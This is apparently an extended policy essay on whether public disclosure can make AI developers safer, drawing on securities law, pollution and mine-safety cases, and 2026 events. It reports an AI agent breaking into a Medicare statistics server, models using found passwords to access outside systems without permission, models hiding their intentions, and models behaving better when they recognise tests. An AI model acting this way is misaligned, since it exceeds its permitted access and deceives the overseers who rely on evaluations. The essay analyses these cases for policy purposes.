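A real case from 2026 did far less damage, but it also affected people who had bought nothing. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Before the break-in, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

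It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read parts of the site's internal program files and created a small test file. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he did not believe it had taken any personal information, though investigations were still under way (*Press conference*, 2026).

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The warning took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Albanese criticised the delay and how OpenAI had reported the breach, and ordered an urgent review (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

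The Australian agency that ran the website never had the chance to weigh the agent's risks against its benefits. It would not have learned from a transparency report for OpenAI's customers that its own server had a security flaw. California's rules on reporting critical safety incidents would probably not have covered the breach, since nobody was hurt.

But the agency could act once it had the right information. Its staff saw the email the next day, started to strengthen the site's security, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. So bystanders sometimes lack information they could use, as investors did. A warning helps them only if it is specific, prompt and sent to them directly.

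### Readers who can act when users cannot

Supporters of disclosure have a good reply to the example of the fifty million subscribers. Even if subscribers will not reject a dangerous model, supporters can expect others to act on a published report, including insurers, journalists, legislators and the developer's own staff. Publicity has had this kind of effect on some polluters.

The Australian case supports them, since nobody involved had to be an OpenAI customer. A reporter obtained OpenAI's email to the government, and the other documents came out because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. The breach has also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

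These readers have their own interests, however. An insurer cares about what it may have to pay. If its policy covers the first $1 billion of a trillion-dollar disaster, a 2 percent chance of that disaster adds about $20 million to the premium, a thousandth of the $20 billion in expected harm. Business customers will press for changes that protect their own operations, which may or may not help outsiders.

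In one respect, employees have more influence over a developer than its customers do, because the developer needs a small number of people with rare skills. Anthropic's prospectus lists the loss of key staff as a risk. Employees can read a published report to learn what other teams have found, and someone considering a job offer can find in it a reason to decline. But many employees own shares in the company, so they may lose a lot of money by refusing to work on a profitable model.

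Legislators are the most promising readers, because they answer to bystanders as well as customers. A report showing a 2 percent risk would give them grounds to restrict the model. But the government would then be deciding how much danger is acceptable, a decision the Securities Act left to buyers. Disclosure may still be the best way to inform that decision, but someone with power over the developer has to make it.

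### What Anthropic told investors

The 1933 Act itself applied to a frontier developer when Anthropic sold shares to the public. The risk section of its registration statement of 26 October 2026 was more than four times as long as Meta's, according to a count in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports 93 pages of risks, compared with 38 for SpaceX.

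Some of those pages would interest bystanders. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had accessed real outside systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also told investors that its models were getting better at defeating some safety techniques, for example by hiding what they were trying to do.

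A long risk section may not be frank, because lawyers write it partly to protect the company. An investor cannot easily sue over a danger the company warned her about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and thought it played down the danger "quite a lot", with only brief mentions of existential risk. Mills called the same warnings the wildest in the history of public offerings. They were applying different standards, since Anthropic said much more about catastrophe than other companies do but less than Mowshowitz believes the danger deserves.

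The most important disclosure came in an amendment on 10 November. Anthropic said it had met a threshold that its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets for AI that speeds up AI research. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, one way to meet it is to make as much progress in a year as two years would have brought at the earlier pace. Automated research, and not just extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Bystanders have reason to care because Anthropic warned that its models might improve faster than its safety measures.

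Zinner compared three versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic said it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, AP (2026) reported that an independent group had found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. In the 10 November amendment, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and the overall pace of progress.

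Zinner, who shares the byline with a bot, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. If the search was thorough, anyone who followed only the company's safety publications could have missed the news. The safety report for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had come out the day before and said only that this model had not met the threshold. Securities law had led to the disclosure of an important safety fact that SB 53 does not require developers to publish.

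### What matters to an investor

Securities law can do this because it makes companies disclose whatever is material to a reasonable investor. For an uncertain event, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be, as Strauss and colleagues explain. A 2 percent chance of losing a $200 billion company is easily material. The test therefore covers unlikely disasters, but only if they would also be disasters for the company.

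It works less well for harm that falls on others and never costs the company much. For a business as large as OpenAI, the Medicare breach might not have been material. Ortutay quotes a passage from Anthropic's prospectus that lists "safety incidents" alongside "reputational harm" as things that could damage the company's business.

Investors also received the conclusion about the threshold without most of the evidence. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR, the outside evaluator that had examined the company's research, said it could not pass on forecasts for future models because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy leaves readers unable to check the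 forecast.

Even a complete account might have led investors to react in the opposite way from what a bystander would want. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company would otherwise lose to its rivals. A shareholder who agrees should be pleased to hear that progress has doubled, and might pay more for the shares.

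Anthropic warned of catastrophe at great length and still found eager buyers for its shares. On 17 November, it expected to sell 825 million shares at between $70 and $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The next day it sold more shares than that, at $83 each. The sale raised a record amount, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and trading opened at $111.50, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. Investors had much else to think about that month, so these prices do not show how they reacted to the news about the threshold.

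### What shareholders can do

Shareholders who did want Anthropic to act more safely would have little formal power. Investors valued the company at more than $2 trillion at the opening price, so the shares in the offering amounted to only about a twentieth of it. The founders hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and on those matters the buyers would lose any vote the founders opposed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board.

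Investors can still sell their shares. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money, and Anthropic may need a lot more. Mowshowitz estimates that the company has roughly $800 billion in computing commitments and had $131 billion in cash before the offering. But investors mostly sell when they expect lower profits, so the threat of selling would support safety only when safety was also good for business.

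On 30 November, 12 days after the offering was priced, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Investors who had bought the shares for fast growth had no vote on the pause. If they had controlled the board, they might have resisted it because it delayed sales. Weak shareholder control may therefore be good for bystanders as long as the founders and trustees choose well, but bystanders have no vote on those choices either.

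Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they need at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A hospital patient harmed by the company's conduct cannot bring such a suit unless she also owns enough shares.

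### Using the SEC to govern AI

In October 2025, when Anthropic was still a private company, Ilan Strauss, Tim O'Reilly and two colleagues at the Social Science Research Council proposed making securities disclosure the starting point for AI oversight. They wanted the SEC to explain which AI risks companies must disclose and to punish false claims. Companies would explain how they manage AI risks in every annual report, and would disclose serious AI incidents on Form 8-K, the SEC's form for urgent news.

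The model for this was a 2023 SEC rule that requires companies to report a material cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. Strauss and colleagues think the rule has worked, because companies now report attacks faster and in ways that are easier to compare.

They also showed that companies were disclosing little about AI risk. They collected 7,856 urgent filings that mentioned AI, made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025, almost all of which concerned business deals or financial results. This is good evidence of what the filings contained but weaker evidence that companies were hiding anything, because the researchers would also have to show that material incidents had occurred.

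The plan by Strauss and colleagues would not have covered OpenAI or Anthropic at the time, because both were private and did not have to file public reports. A 2012 law had let companies stay private for longer, partly by raising the number of shareholders that triggers public reporting from 500 to 2,000. Strauss and colleagues wanted Congress to reverse it. Anthropic has since gone public by choice, but a rule for listed companies would still not cover any developer that stays private.

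They present their focus on material harm as an advantage over laws like California's, which apply above "arbitrary technical thresholds" of computing power. Courts do already know how to apply a materiality standard, and it would cover a dangerous model of any size. But their own examples of material incidents mainly hurt the company or its customers: major outages, systematic model failures, mistakes that require widespread repairs for customers, and the loss of access to another company's model.

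Under that rule, OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Medicare breach even if its shares had been publicly traded. The time limit for reporting would start only when the company decided the incident was important to investors, which it might never have done. To cover such cases, the SEC would have to add a separate test based on harm to other people.

The "Public Risk Statement" that Chakravorti proposed for Anthropic would use that kind of test. Delaware already requires something similar of public benefit corporations, which, as Chakravorti points out, must report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. By his account, Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts but not their results, and the law requires the company to send the report only to shareholders.

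## Has publication ever reduced harm to people who are not buyers?

Publication has reduced harm to non-buyers in several American cases. After the facts became public, water utilities broke health rules less often, mines and factories became safer, and gas wells put less salt into nearby streams. These harms were common enough to count, and usually some of the people who saw the information could put pressure on the company. A rare AI catastrophe would not happen often enough to count. Public criticism has had some effect on what AI developers publish, but there is little evidence that it has made them act more safely.

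### The toxics database

Since 1987, American factories that release more than a set amount of certain toxic chemicals have had to report the quantities. The government publishes the reports in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory, but the reporting program doesn't limit the releases. Reported emissions fell by about 40 percent between 1988 and 1999.

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that when the first figures came out in June 1989, newspapers were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. Companies in the database lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day of release. In 1997 Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen furthest later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. The neighbours would have benefited from these cuts even though investors may have been more worried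 about fines and clean-up costs than about them.

It is hard to know how much of the 40 percent fall publication caused. Nobody had kept such records before the database existed, so there is no earlier trend for comparison, and other pollution rules were in force at the same time. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* used differences between states' rules to study petroleum refineries and found signs that some of the fall was a side effect of ordinary limits on other pollutants.

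The companies also estimated their own emissions. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large cuts that companies reported. They concluded that plants were not reporting their lead and nitric acid emissions accurately. The air people breathed may therefore have improved much less than the database suggests.

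### Mines and factories

Later researchers had better comparison groups. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made mine owners registered with the SEC include their safety records in their financial reports, although the government already published those records elsewhere. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that safety citations and injuries each fell by about 11 percent.

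The miners gained because existing information reached a new audience. The draft paper *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?* found that when a company disclosed that an inspector had found an imminent danger, it lost an average of 0.39 percent of its value, or $7.8 million for a company worth $2 billion. Productivity also appeared to fall, as one would expect if managers had slowed work to make it safer. But a few months before the law passed, an explosion killed 29 people at the Upper Big Branch mine, which belonged to a listed company. Other listed companies may therefore have had reasons besides the law to improve safety.

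The most striking result comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety. In 2009 it began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade journals whenever an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. OSHA did not disclose the cutoff, so Johnson (2017), in *Regulation by Shaming*, could compare areas around workplaces fined just above it with areas around workplaces fined just below it. The two groups differed little except in publicity.

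After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 percent fewer violations, and serious accidents also fell. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected site by 28 to 48 percent, so a press release about a neighbour seems to have reduced violations more than an inspection would. Johnson's draft estimated that one press release was equivalent to at least 40 inspections. The published version raised this to 210, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). An estimate that changes fivefold between drafts depends heavily on its assumptions, so the 73 percent figure is a better guide.

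The improvement occurred only in areas with strong unions, even at workplaces without a union. Johnson thinks the publicity gave workers something to bargain with. Customers can matter too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy describes a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. It also reports that company lawyers told a former head of OSHA their clients feared the press release more than the fine.

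OSHA published its own inspectors' findings, so readers did not have to rely on the company's account. Readers of the toxics database had to trust what companies reported about themselves, as readers of most AI transparency reports still do.

### Water from taps and streams

In 1996 Congress required water utilities to send or show their customers an annual report that includes any breaches of health standards. The customers are buyers, but almost every utility is a local monopoly, so they have about as little power to refuse the product as a bystander does.

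In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) followed 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The larger utilities, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced violations by 30 to 44 percent. In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) matched similar utilities across the country. They found that violations fell by about a third and that the reduction lasted for at least the four years they could observe.

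The researchers also tried to work out why. Mailing the report had little reliably detectable effect beyond that of publishing it. Utilities responded in much the same way whatever their customers' income, race or politics. Customer anger therefore seems an unlikely explanation, and the researchers think it more likely that utilities learned something from having to compile the figures. They reached this view by elimination, since they had no records of what utilities changed.

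Their data are seriously incomplete, since government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76 percent of health violations to the federal database. Some utilities may also have timed their samples to get better results. Lori Bennear and other colleagues had found evidence of this in Massachusetts. If publication encouraged the practice, part of the reported improvement was not real.

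Fracking disclosure rules provide a cleaner test. Fracking companies pump fluid into deep rock to extract oil and gas, and their wells bring up large amounts of salty, toxic wastewater. Starting around 2010, many states required operators to disclose the location, operator and chemicals of each new well. *Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) uses data on 154,324 wells in 16 states, along with 325,351 water-quality readings. It compares watersheds with fracking to nearby ones without it, before and after each state's rule took effect.

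After the disclosure rules took effect, concentrations of four salts typical of fracking wastewater fell by 9 to 14 percent, although the result for one of them, bromide, was mostly too uncertain to count. Salt levels usually spike three to six months after drilling starts, when a well produces most of its wastewater, and these spikes shrank by 22 percent. Other kinds of water pollution did not fall in the same way, and neither did salt levels near conventional wells, which the rules did not cover. Companies drilled slightly fewer wells, but most of the improvement seems to have come from handling the waste better and spilling less of it.

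This is the best evidence that disclosure can protect outsiders, because Bonetti and colleagues used readings from water monitoring stations instead of the companies' reports. They also have evidence of how disclosure worked. Local press coverage, anti-fracking protests and volunteer numbers at local campaign groups all increased once the rules were in force, and the water improved more in counties that had a newspaper or an environmental group. Such counties may differ in other ways. States may also have passed the rules because people were already angry, but the researchers tested for this and found little sign that it explained the timing.

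### Where disclosure failed

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider collected failures of disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), covering mortgage papers, medical consent forms, online contracts and similar documents. Most people do not read them, and those who do often misunderstand them or decide as they would have anyway. Yannis Bakos and two colleagues found that only one or two in every thousand people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers keep requiring disclosure because it looks like action and costs the government almost nothing.

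They are right about ordinary readers, and their book gives good reason to doubt that the public will study a long transparency report. But most of their cases involve one person with a form and a decision to make. The fracking rules did not depend on each resident reading the disclosures. Few people living near a well would have looked up its chemicals, but a local campaign group could do it for them.

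Disclosure meant for outsiders' benefit has failed too. The Dodd-Frank Act also made listed companies report whether their products might contain minerals that financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of Congo. Maciá (2023), in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*, notes that few researchers have tested whether such rules put any pressure on companies. This one did, but many companies responded by avoiding the region's minerals altogether, which was easier than finding out whether a particular mine financed armed groups. Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt found in 2018 that battles, looting and violence against civilians had increased in gold-mining areas after the law passed. The Congolese government had also banned mining for several months, so the disclosure rule may not be entirely to blame.

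### What the successes had in common

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared eighteen disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argue that a policy works only if people can easily use the information when making a decision they already face, their response matters to the company, and the company notices that response and is able to improve.

The cases above suggest that publication is more likely to reduce harm when the figures can be compared across companies, so that people can see which are doing badly. It also helps if the harm recurs, because the company can then learn what causes it and others can check whether the company has improved. People need to know who is to blame, and some of them need a way to make the company take notice.

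| | Comparable number | Repeated harm | Identifiable culprit | Audience with leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics database | Amount of each chemical, by the company's own estimate | Yes | The factory | Investors, newspapers |
| Mine-safety records | Citations and injuries | Yes | The mine's owner | Investors |
| OSHA press releases | Violations and the fine | Yes | The named workplace | Workers where unions are strong |
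| Drinking-water reports | Breaches of health standards | Yes | The local utility | Apparently the utility's own managers |
| Fracking disclosure | Little beyond lists of chemicals | Yes | The well's operator, though not for a particular leak | Newspapers, campaigners |
| Everyday AI failures | Some test scores | Yes | Often the developer | Business customers, staff, newspapers |
| AI catastrophe | None | No | Possibly nobody | Legislators and staff, if they act beforehand |

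No single feature seems essential. The fracking rules worked without a simple score. Salt in a stream could rarely be traced to one operator, but protesters knew which companies had wells nearby. Every success involved a frequent harm, but this is partly because researchers need frequent harms to measure whether disclosure works.

### Frequent AI failures and rare disasters

Everyday AI failures meet the conditions fairly well. Models give dangerous answers and leak private data often enough for outsiders to score them. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index, described in the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. A business could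 use such a score to choose between two models, and a developer could work to raise it.

The score would be less useful for judging the risk of a catastrophe, because it does not measure how much damage a model could do once someone gets past its refusals. The hospital-hacking model refuses 98 percent of attempts, so it could rank near the top, above a weak model that answers everything but may be harmless.

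Companies may also improve a published number without reducing the harm it measures. When New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgeons' patients, surgeons operated on healthier people and the sickest patients fared worse, according to a 2003 study by David Dranove and colleagues. An AI developer could likewise train its model to refuse the kinds of request that appear in the tests.

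Supporters of disclosure might answer that the public could watch for warning signs instead of waiting for a catastrophe. OSHA inspectors count missing guardrails as well as deaths. Developers could likewise report how often testers broke their safeguards, or how often an agent entered a system without permission, as an OpenAI agent did in the Australian Medicare breach. This is the most promising way to apply the lesson of these cases to AI. But inspectors know from many past falls that missing guardrails are dangerous. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so nobody knows which warning signs would precede one, or how many near misses would.

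It would also be very hard to tell whether publication was preventing catastrophes. Suppose ten developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a disclosure law halves that chance. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 percent, without the law and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, with it. Such a decade would be weak evidence for the law. A single catastrophe would be weak evidence against it, since at least one is more likely than not with or without the law. Bonetti and colleagues, by contrast, had hundreds of thousands of water readings to help them detect a change of about a tenth.

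Blame may also be harder to assign, because a criminal who uses a downloaded model on a private computer might leave no sign of which model it was. Staff leverage is more promising. Johnson's result on unions supports the idea that a developer's employees could use a damaging report to demand changes, since their rare skills give them bargaining power even without a union.

### Late reports that appeared after criticism

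Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics thought this broke promises Google had made to the American government and at an international summit. A six-page report followed, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called "meager". Google told Fortune that it was inaccurate to say it had broken its commitments. Google appeared to provide a longer report in late June, according to an August article in Fortune. That month, British lawmakers were accusing the company of a breach of trust over the delay.

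xAI's Grok 4 had a similar history. The company released the model in July 2025 with no safety report, researchers at rival developers complained publicly, and a report appeared in August.

In both cases, publication came soon after criticism, so the criticism may well have prompted it. But Google had said that a fuller report would come with the final version of the model, and it might have published one at the same time even if nobody had complained. Neither case shows that the developer made its model safer, and readers got the documents only after the models were in use.

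Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now lists reports on many models, including a small video generator. California's law has required basic reports on frontier models since January 2026, so we cannot tell how much of any apparent improvement since then is due to criticism and how much to the law.

### Do rankings change what developers do?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and every company scored in both editions disclosed something new. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions. This is the clearest evidence that a ranking has changed developers' conduct, because the researchers could see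 what was new in the reports.

The gain did not last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of about 41. Meta's score halved, and Mistral's fell by more than two-thirds. The researchers had changed the questions and made several harder, so the two years' scores are not strictly comparable. But some companies also withheld facts they used to publish, such as the computing power and energy AI21 Labs used in training. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before. The harder questions cannot fully explain these changes, though the researchers had also contacted a different set of companies.

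Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but see little to gain from a very good one. If so, a ranking can stop a large developer from falling far behind its rivals, but it gives them no reason to improve together. A high score is also not a safety rating, because the questions cover matters such as water use and the company's organisation chart.

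The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades safety practices more directly. Its stated aim is "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Seven experts graded nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded the previous winter, only Meta improved, four did worse and three stayed the same. Some of this may be because the reviewers expected more now that models were more capable.

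The grades did not stop the leading companies from retreating on safety. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. The same four companies and xAI also published fuller safety frameworks, but they did so as American and European legal deadlines approached. The institute presents the frameworks and the deadlines together, so public pressure may not explain the improvement.

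The institute also urged Anthropic in July to restore its promise to pause. Anthropic paused new releases on 30 November, but by then it had sold shares to the public and told investors about its accelerating research. Either of these, or something Anthropic saw in its own tests, could have mattered more to the decision to pause than a grade.

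## What would make a developer's published safety claims reliable?

A developer's published safety claims would be more reliable with agreed ways of measuring danger, outside checkers whom the developer cannot overrule, and penalties large enough to deter false statements. Investors who read a modern prospectus get some of each. Readers of an AI safety report get few agreed measurements, outside checking on terms the developer has set, and little legal protection against false statements.

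### Figures a stranger can recompute

Suppose Dry Creek, the invented mining company, reports that it has $3 million in the bank. An accountant who has never met the promoters can ask the bank to confirm this. She can also check whether the invoices add up to the costs in the accounts. Another accountant who follows the same rules should arrive at nearly the same profit.

The rules matter because many figures depend on the company's assumptions. If Dry Creek buys a $1 million drill and assumes it will last ten years, it charges $100,000 a year against its income. If it assumes four years, it charges $250,000. With $200,000 of income before that charge, the company reports a $100,000 profit on the first assumption and a $50,000 loss on the second. Modern accounting rules leave the company some choice but require it to state the assumption, so a sceptical reader can redo the calculation.

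Few such accounting rules existed in 1933. In 1938 the SEC said it would accept accounting methods that had "substantial authoritative support", which left the profession to write most of the rules, and the United States had no full-time standards board until 1973. The lack of common safety tests is therefore a poor reason to reject AI disclosure laws outright. But early accountants all measured in dollars, and there is no comparable unit for how dangerous a model is.

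### What a safety test can show

If a model breaks into a replica of a hospital's network, the testers have shown that it can do so. Showing that a model cannot do something is much harder, because when it fails, the testers may have picked the wrong task, run too few tests or not drawn out its full ability.

A badly chosen test can overstate or understate a model's danger. In 2023 researchers at MIT had students with no scientific training question chatbots for an hour, and the chatbots named four possible pandemic pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain them. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues found in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that browsing Wikipedia turned up substantially similar pointers. Without that comparison, the alarming MIT result did not show that chatbots had added to the danger. A developer could make the opposite mistake by testing only whether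 a model recites textbook facts and then reporting that it gives no practical help in a laboratory.

The number of tests also limits what anyone can conclude. If testers run *n* independent tests and see no failures, the true failure rate *p* could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. (This comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.) After 300 clean tests, the model might still fail one time in a hundred. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about three million clean tests, and those tests would have to resemble what real attackers do.

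Testers often have less time than attackers will for elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Suppose a model completes a break-in on 10 percent of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). The nonprofit evaluator METR had 10 business days of access to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release (METR, 2026), half of what the EU's Code of Practice recommends for outside evaluators. A developer that wants a reassuring result can also easily get one by putting slightly less effort into elicitation.

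Models can also recognise tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked several models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. The same year, Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, worked with OpenAI to train models not to break rules secretly. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of such behaviour fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also became more likely to reason that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this belief improved its behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside the test.

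Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but breaks the rules 5 percent of the time when it thinks nobody is testing it. The testers will measure a violation rate of 1 percent, a fifth of the real rate. Running more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in that figure without correcting it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its own argument that models might recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believed. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Financial auditors may have to deal with managers who hide things, but they don't face this problem when they count inventory.

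### When the tests run out

Existing tests can no longer measure the full extent of some abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

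Developers then have to rely on judgment. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered the danger that its models might automate AI research, and METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the models had mastered most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR doubted that people answer such surveys accurately. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers, and METR found roughly that in the autumn. Anthropic planned to revise the report after the criticism, so the outside review improved what the public could read.

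Employees' impressions can differ greatly from measured progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls in which Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both could be true, because a researcher who sets up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for computers to run them. But a safety report that quoted only the first figure would give a very different impression from one that quoted only the second.

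The figure of two also depends on choices, as the life of Dry Creek's drill does. METR started from an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a pace 1.9 times the earlier one in the main analysis, 1.1 to 2.9 times under other choices of method, and 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. An accounting standard would specify which method to use, or at least which one to report first. AI has no such standard, so a developer can choose a defensible method that gives the answer it prefers.

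### Why disclosure needs an expert regulator

Guha and colleagues, who compared disclosure with registration, licensing and auditing, argue that disclosure requires an agency with enough technical expertise to decide which facts to ask for and to verify the answers. It may therefore cost the government more than just publishing what companies report. Guha and colleagues also warn that a law may demand information that nobody knows how to collect.

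An official who reads that a model refuses 98 percent of requests for help hacking a hospital needs to know who wrote the requests, how many there were, and whether the testers could try again after a refusal. Someone without technical training might not think to ask, so California's emergency office can receive a misleading summary and file it in good faith.

The Securities Act's first regulator was barely equipped for the job, but Baldwin Bane's small staff could manage because private accountants had to check the figures and buyers could sue over false ones. An AI law could divide the work in the same way, and several reform plans would have the government accredit private verifiers. The state would then need fewer experts, but it would still need some to tell which verifiers were careful and which were too lenient with developers.

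### How auditors became independent

At a 1933 Senate hearing on the securities bill, Colonel Arthur Carter, representing the accountants, explained that outside auditors checked the work of a company's own controller. Carter answered "our conscience" when Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the auditors.

Congress required an independent accountant but left regulators to define independence. The Federal Trade Commission's first rules barred an accountant from having any financial interest in the client or holding a post there. In 1936 the SEC narrowed the ban on financial interests to "substantial" ones. The following year it rejected an accounting firm because one partner held stock in the client worth more than 1 percent of his fortune. In another early case, the SEC refused to treat an audit of Cornucopia Gold Mines as independent because the man who prepared the balance sheet worked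 for the auditors, served as the mine's chief financial officer and owned some of its shares.

An independent auditor could still miss a great deal. In December 1938, investigators discovered that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, did not exist. Its auditors, Price Waterhouse, had examined the paperwork, as was normal at the time, but had not inspected the inventory or written to the customers who supposedly owed money. The profession soon made both checks standard.

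AI evaluators often rely on information from the company they are assessing, as Price Waterhouse did. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the text. METR stated all of this at the top of its summary, but readers still depended heavily on Anthropic's figures.

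Who pays the auditor also matters. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and three colleagues in 2013, gives unusually good evidence. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the reform changed several things at once, the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from changing who paid the auditors.

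American companies still pay their own auditors. Enron's auditor had earned about as much from consulting for the company as from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, Congress moved the decision to hire auditors from managers to a committee of independent directors and set up a board to inspect the auditors.

### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

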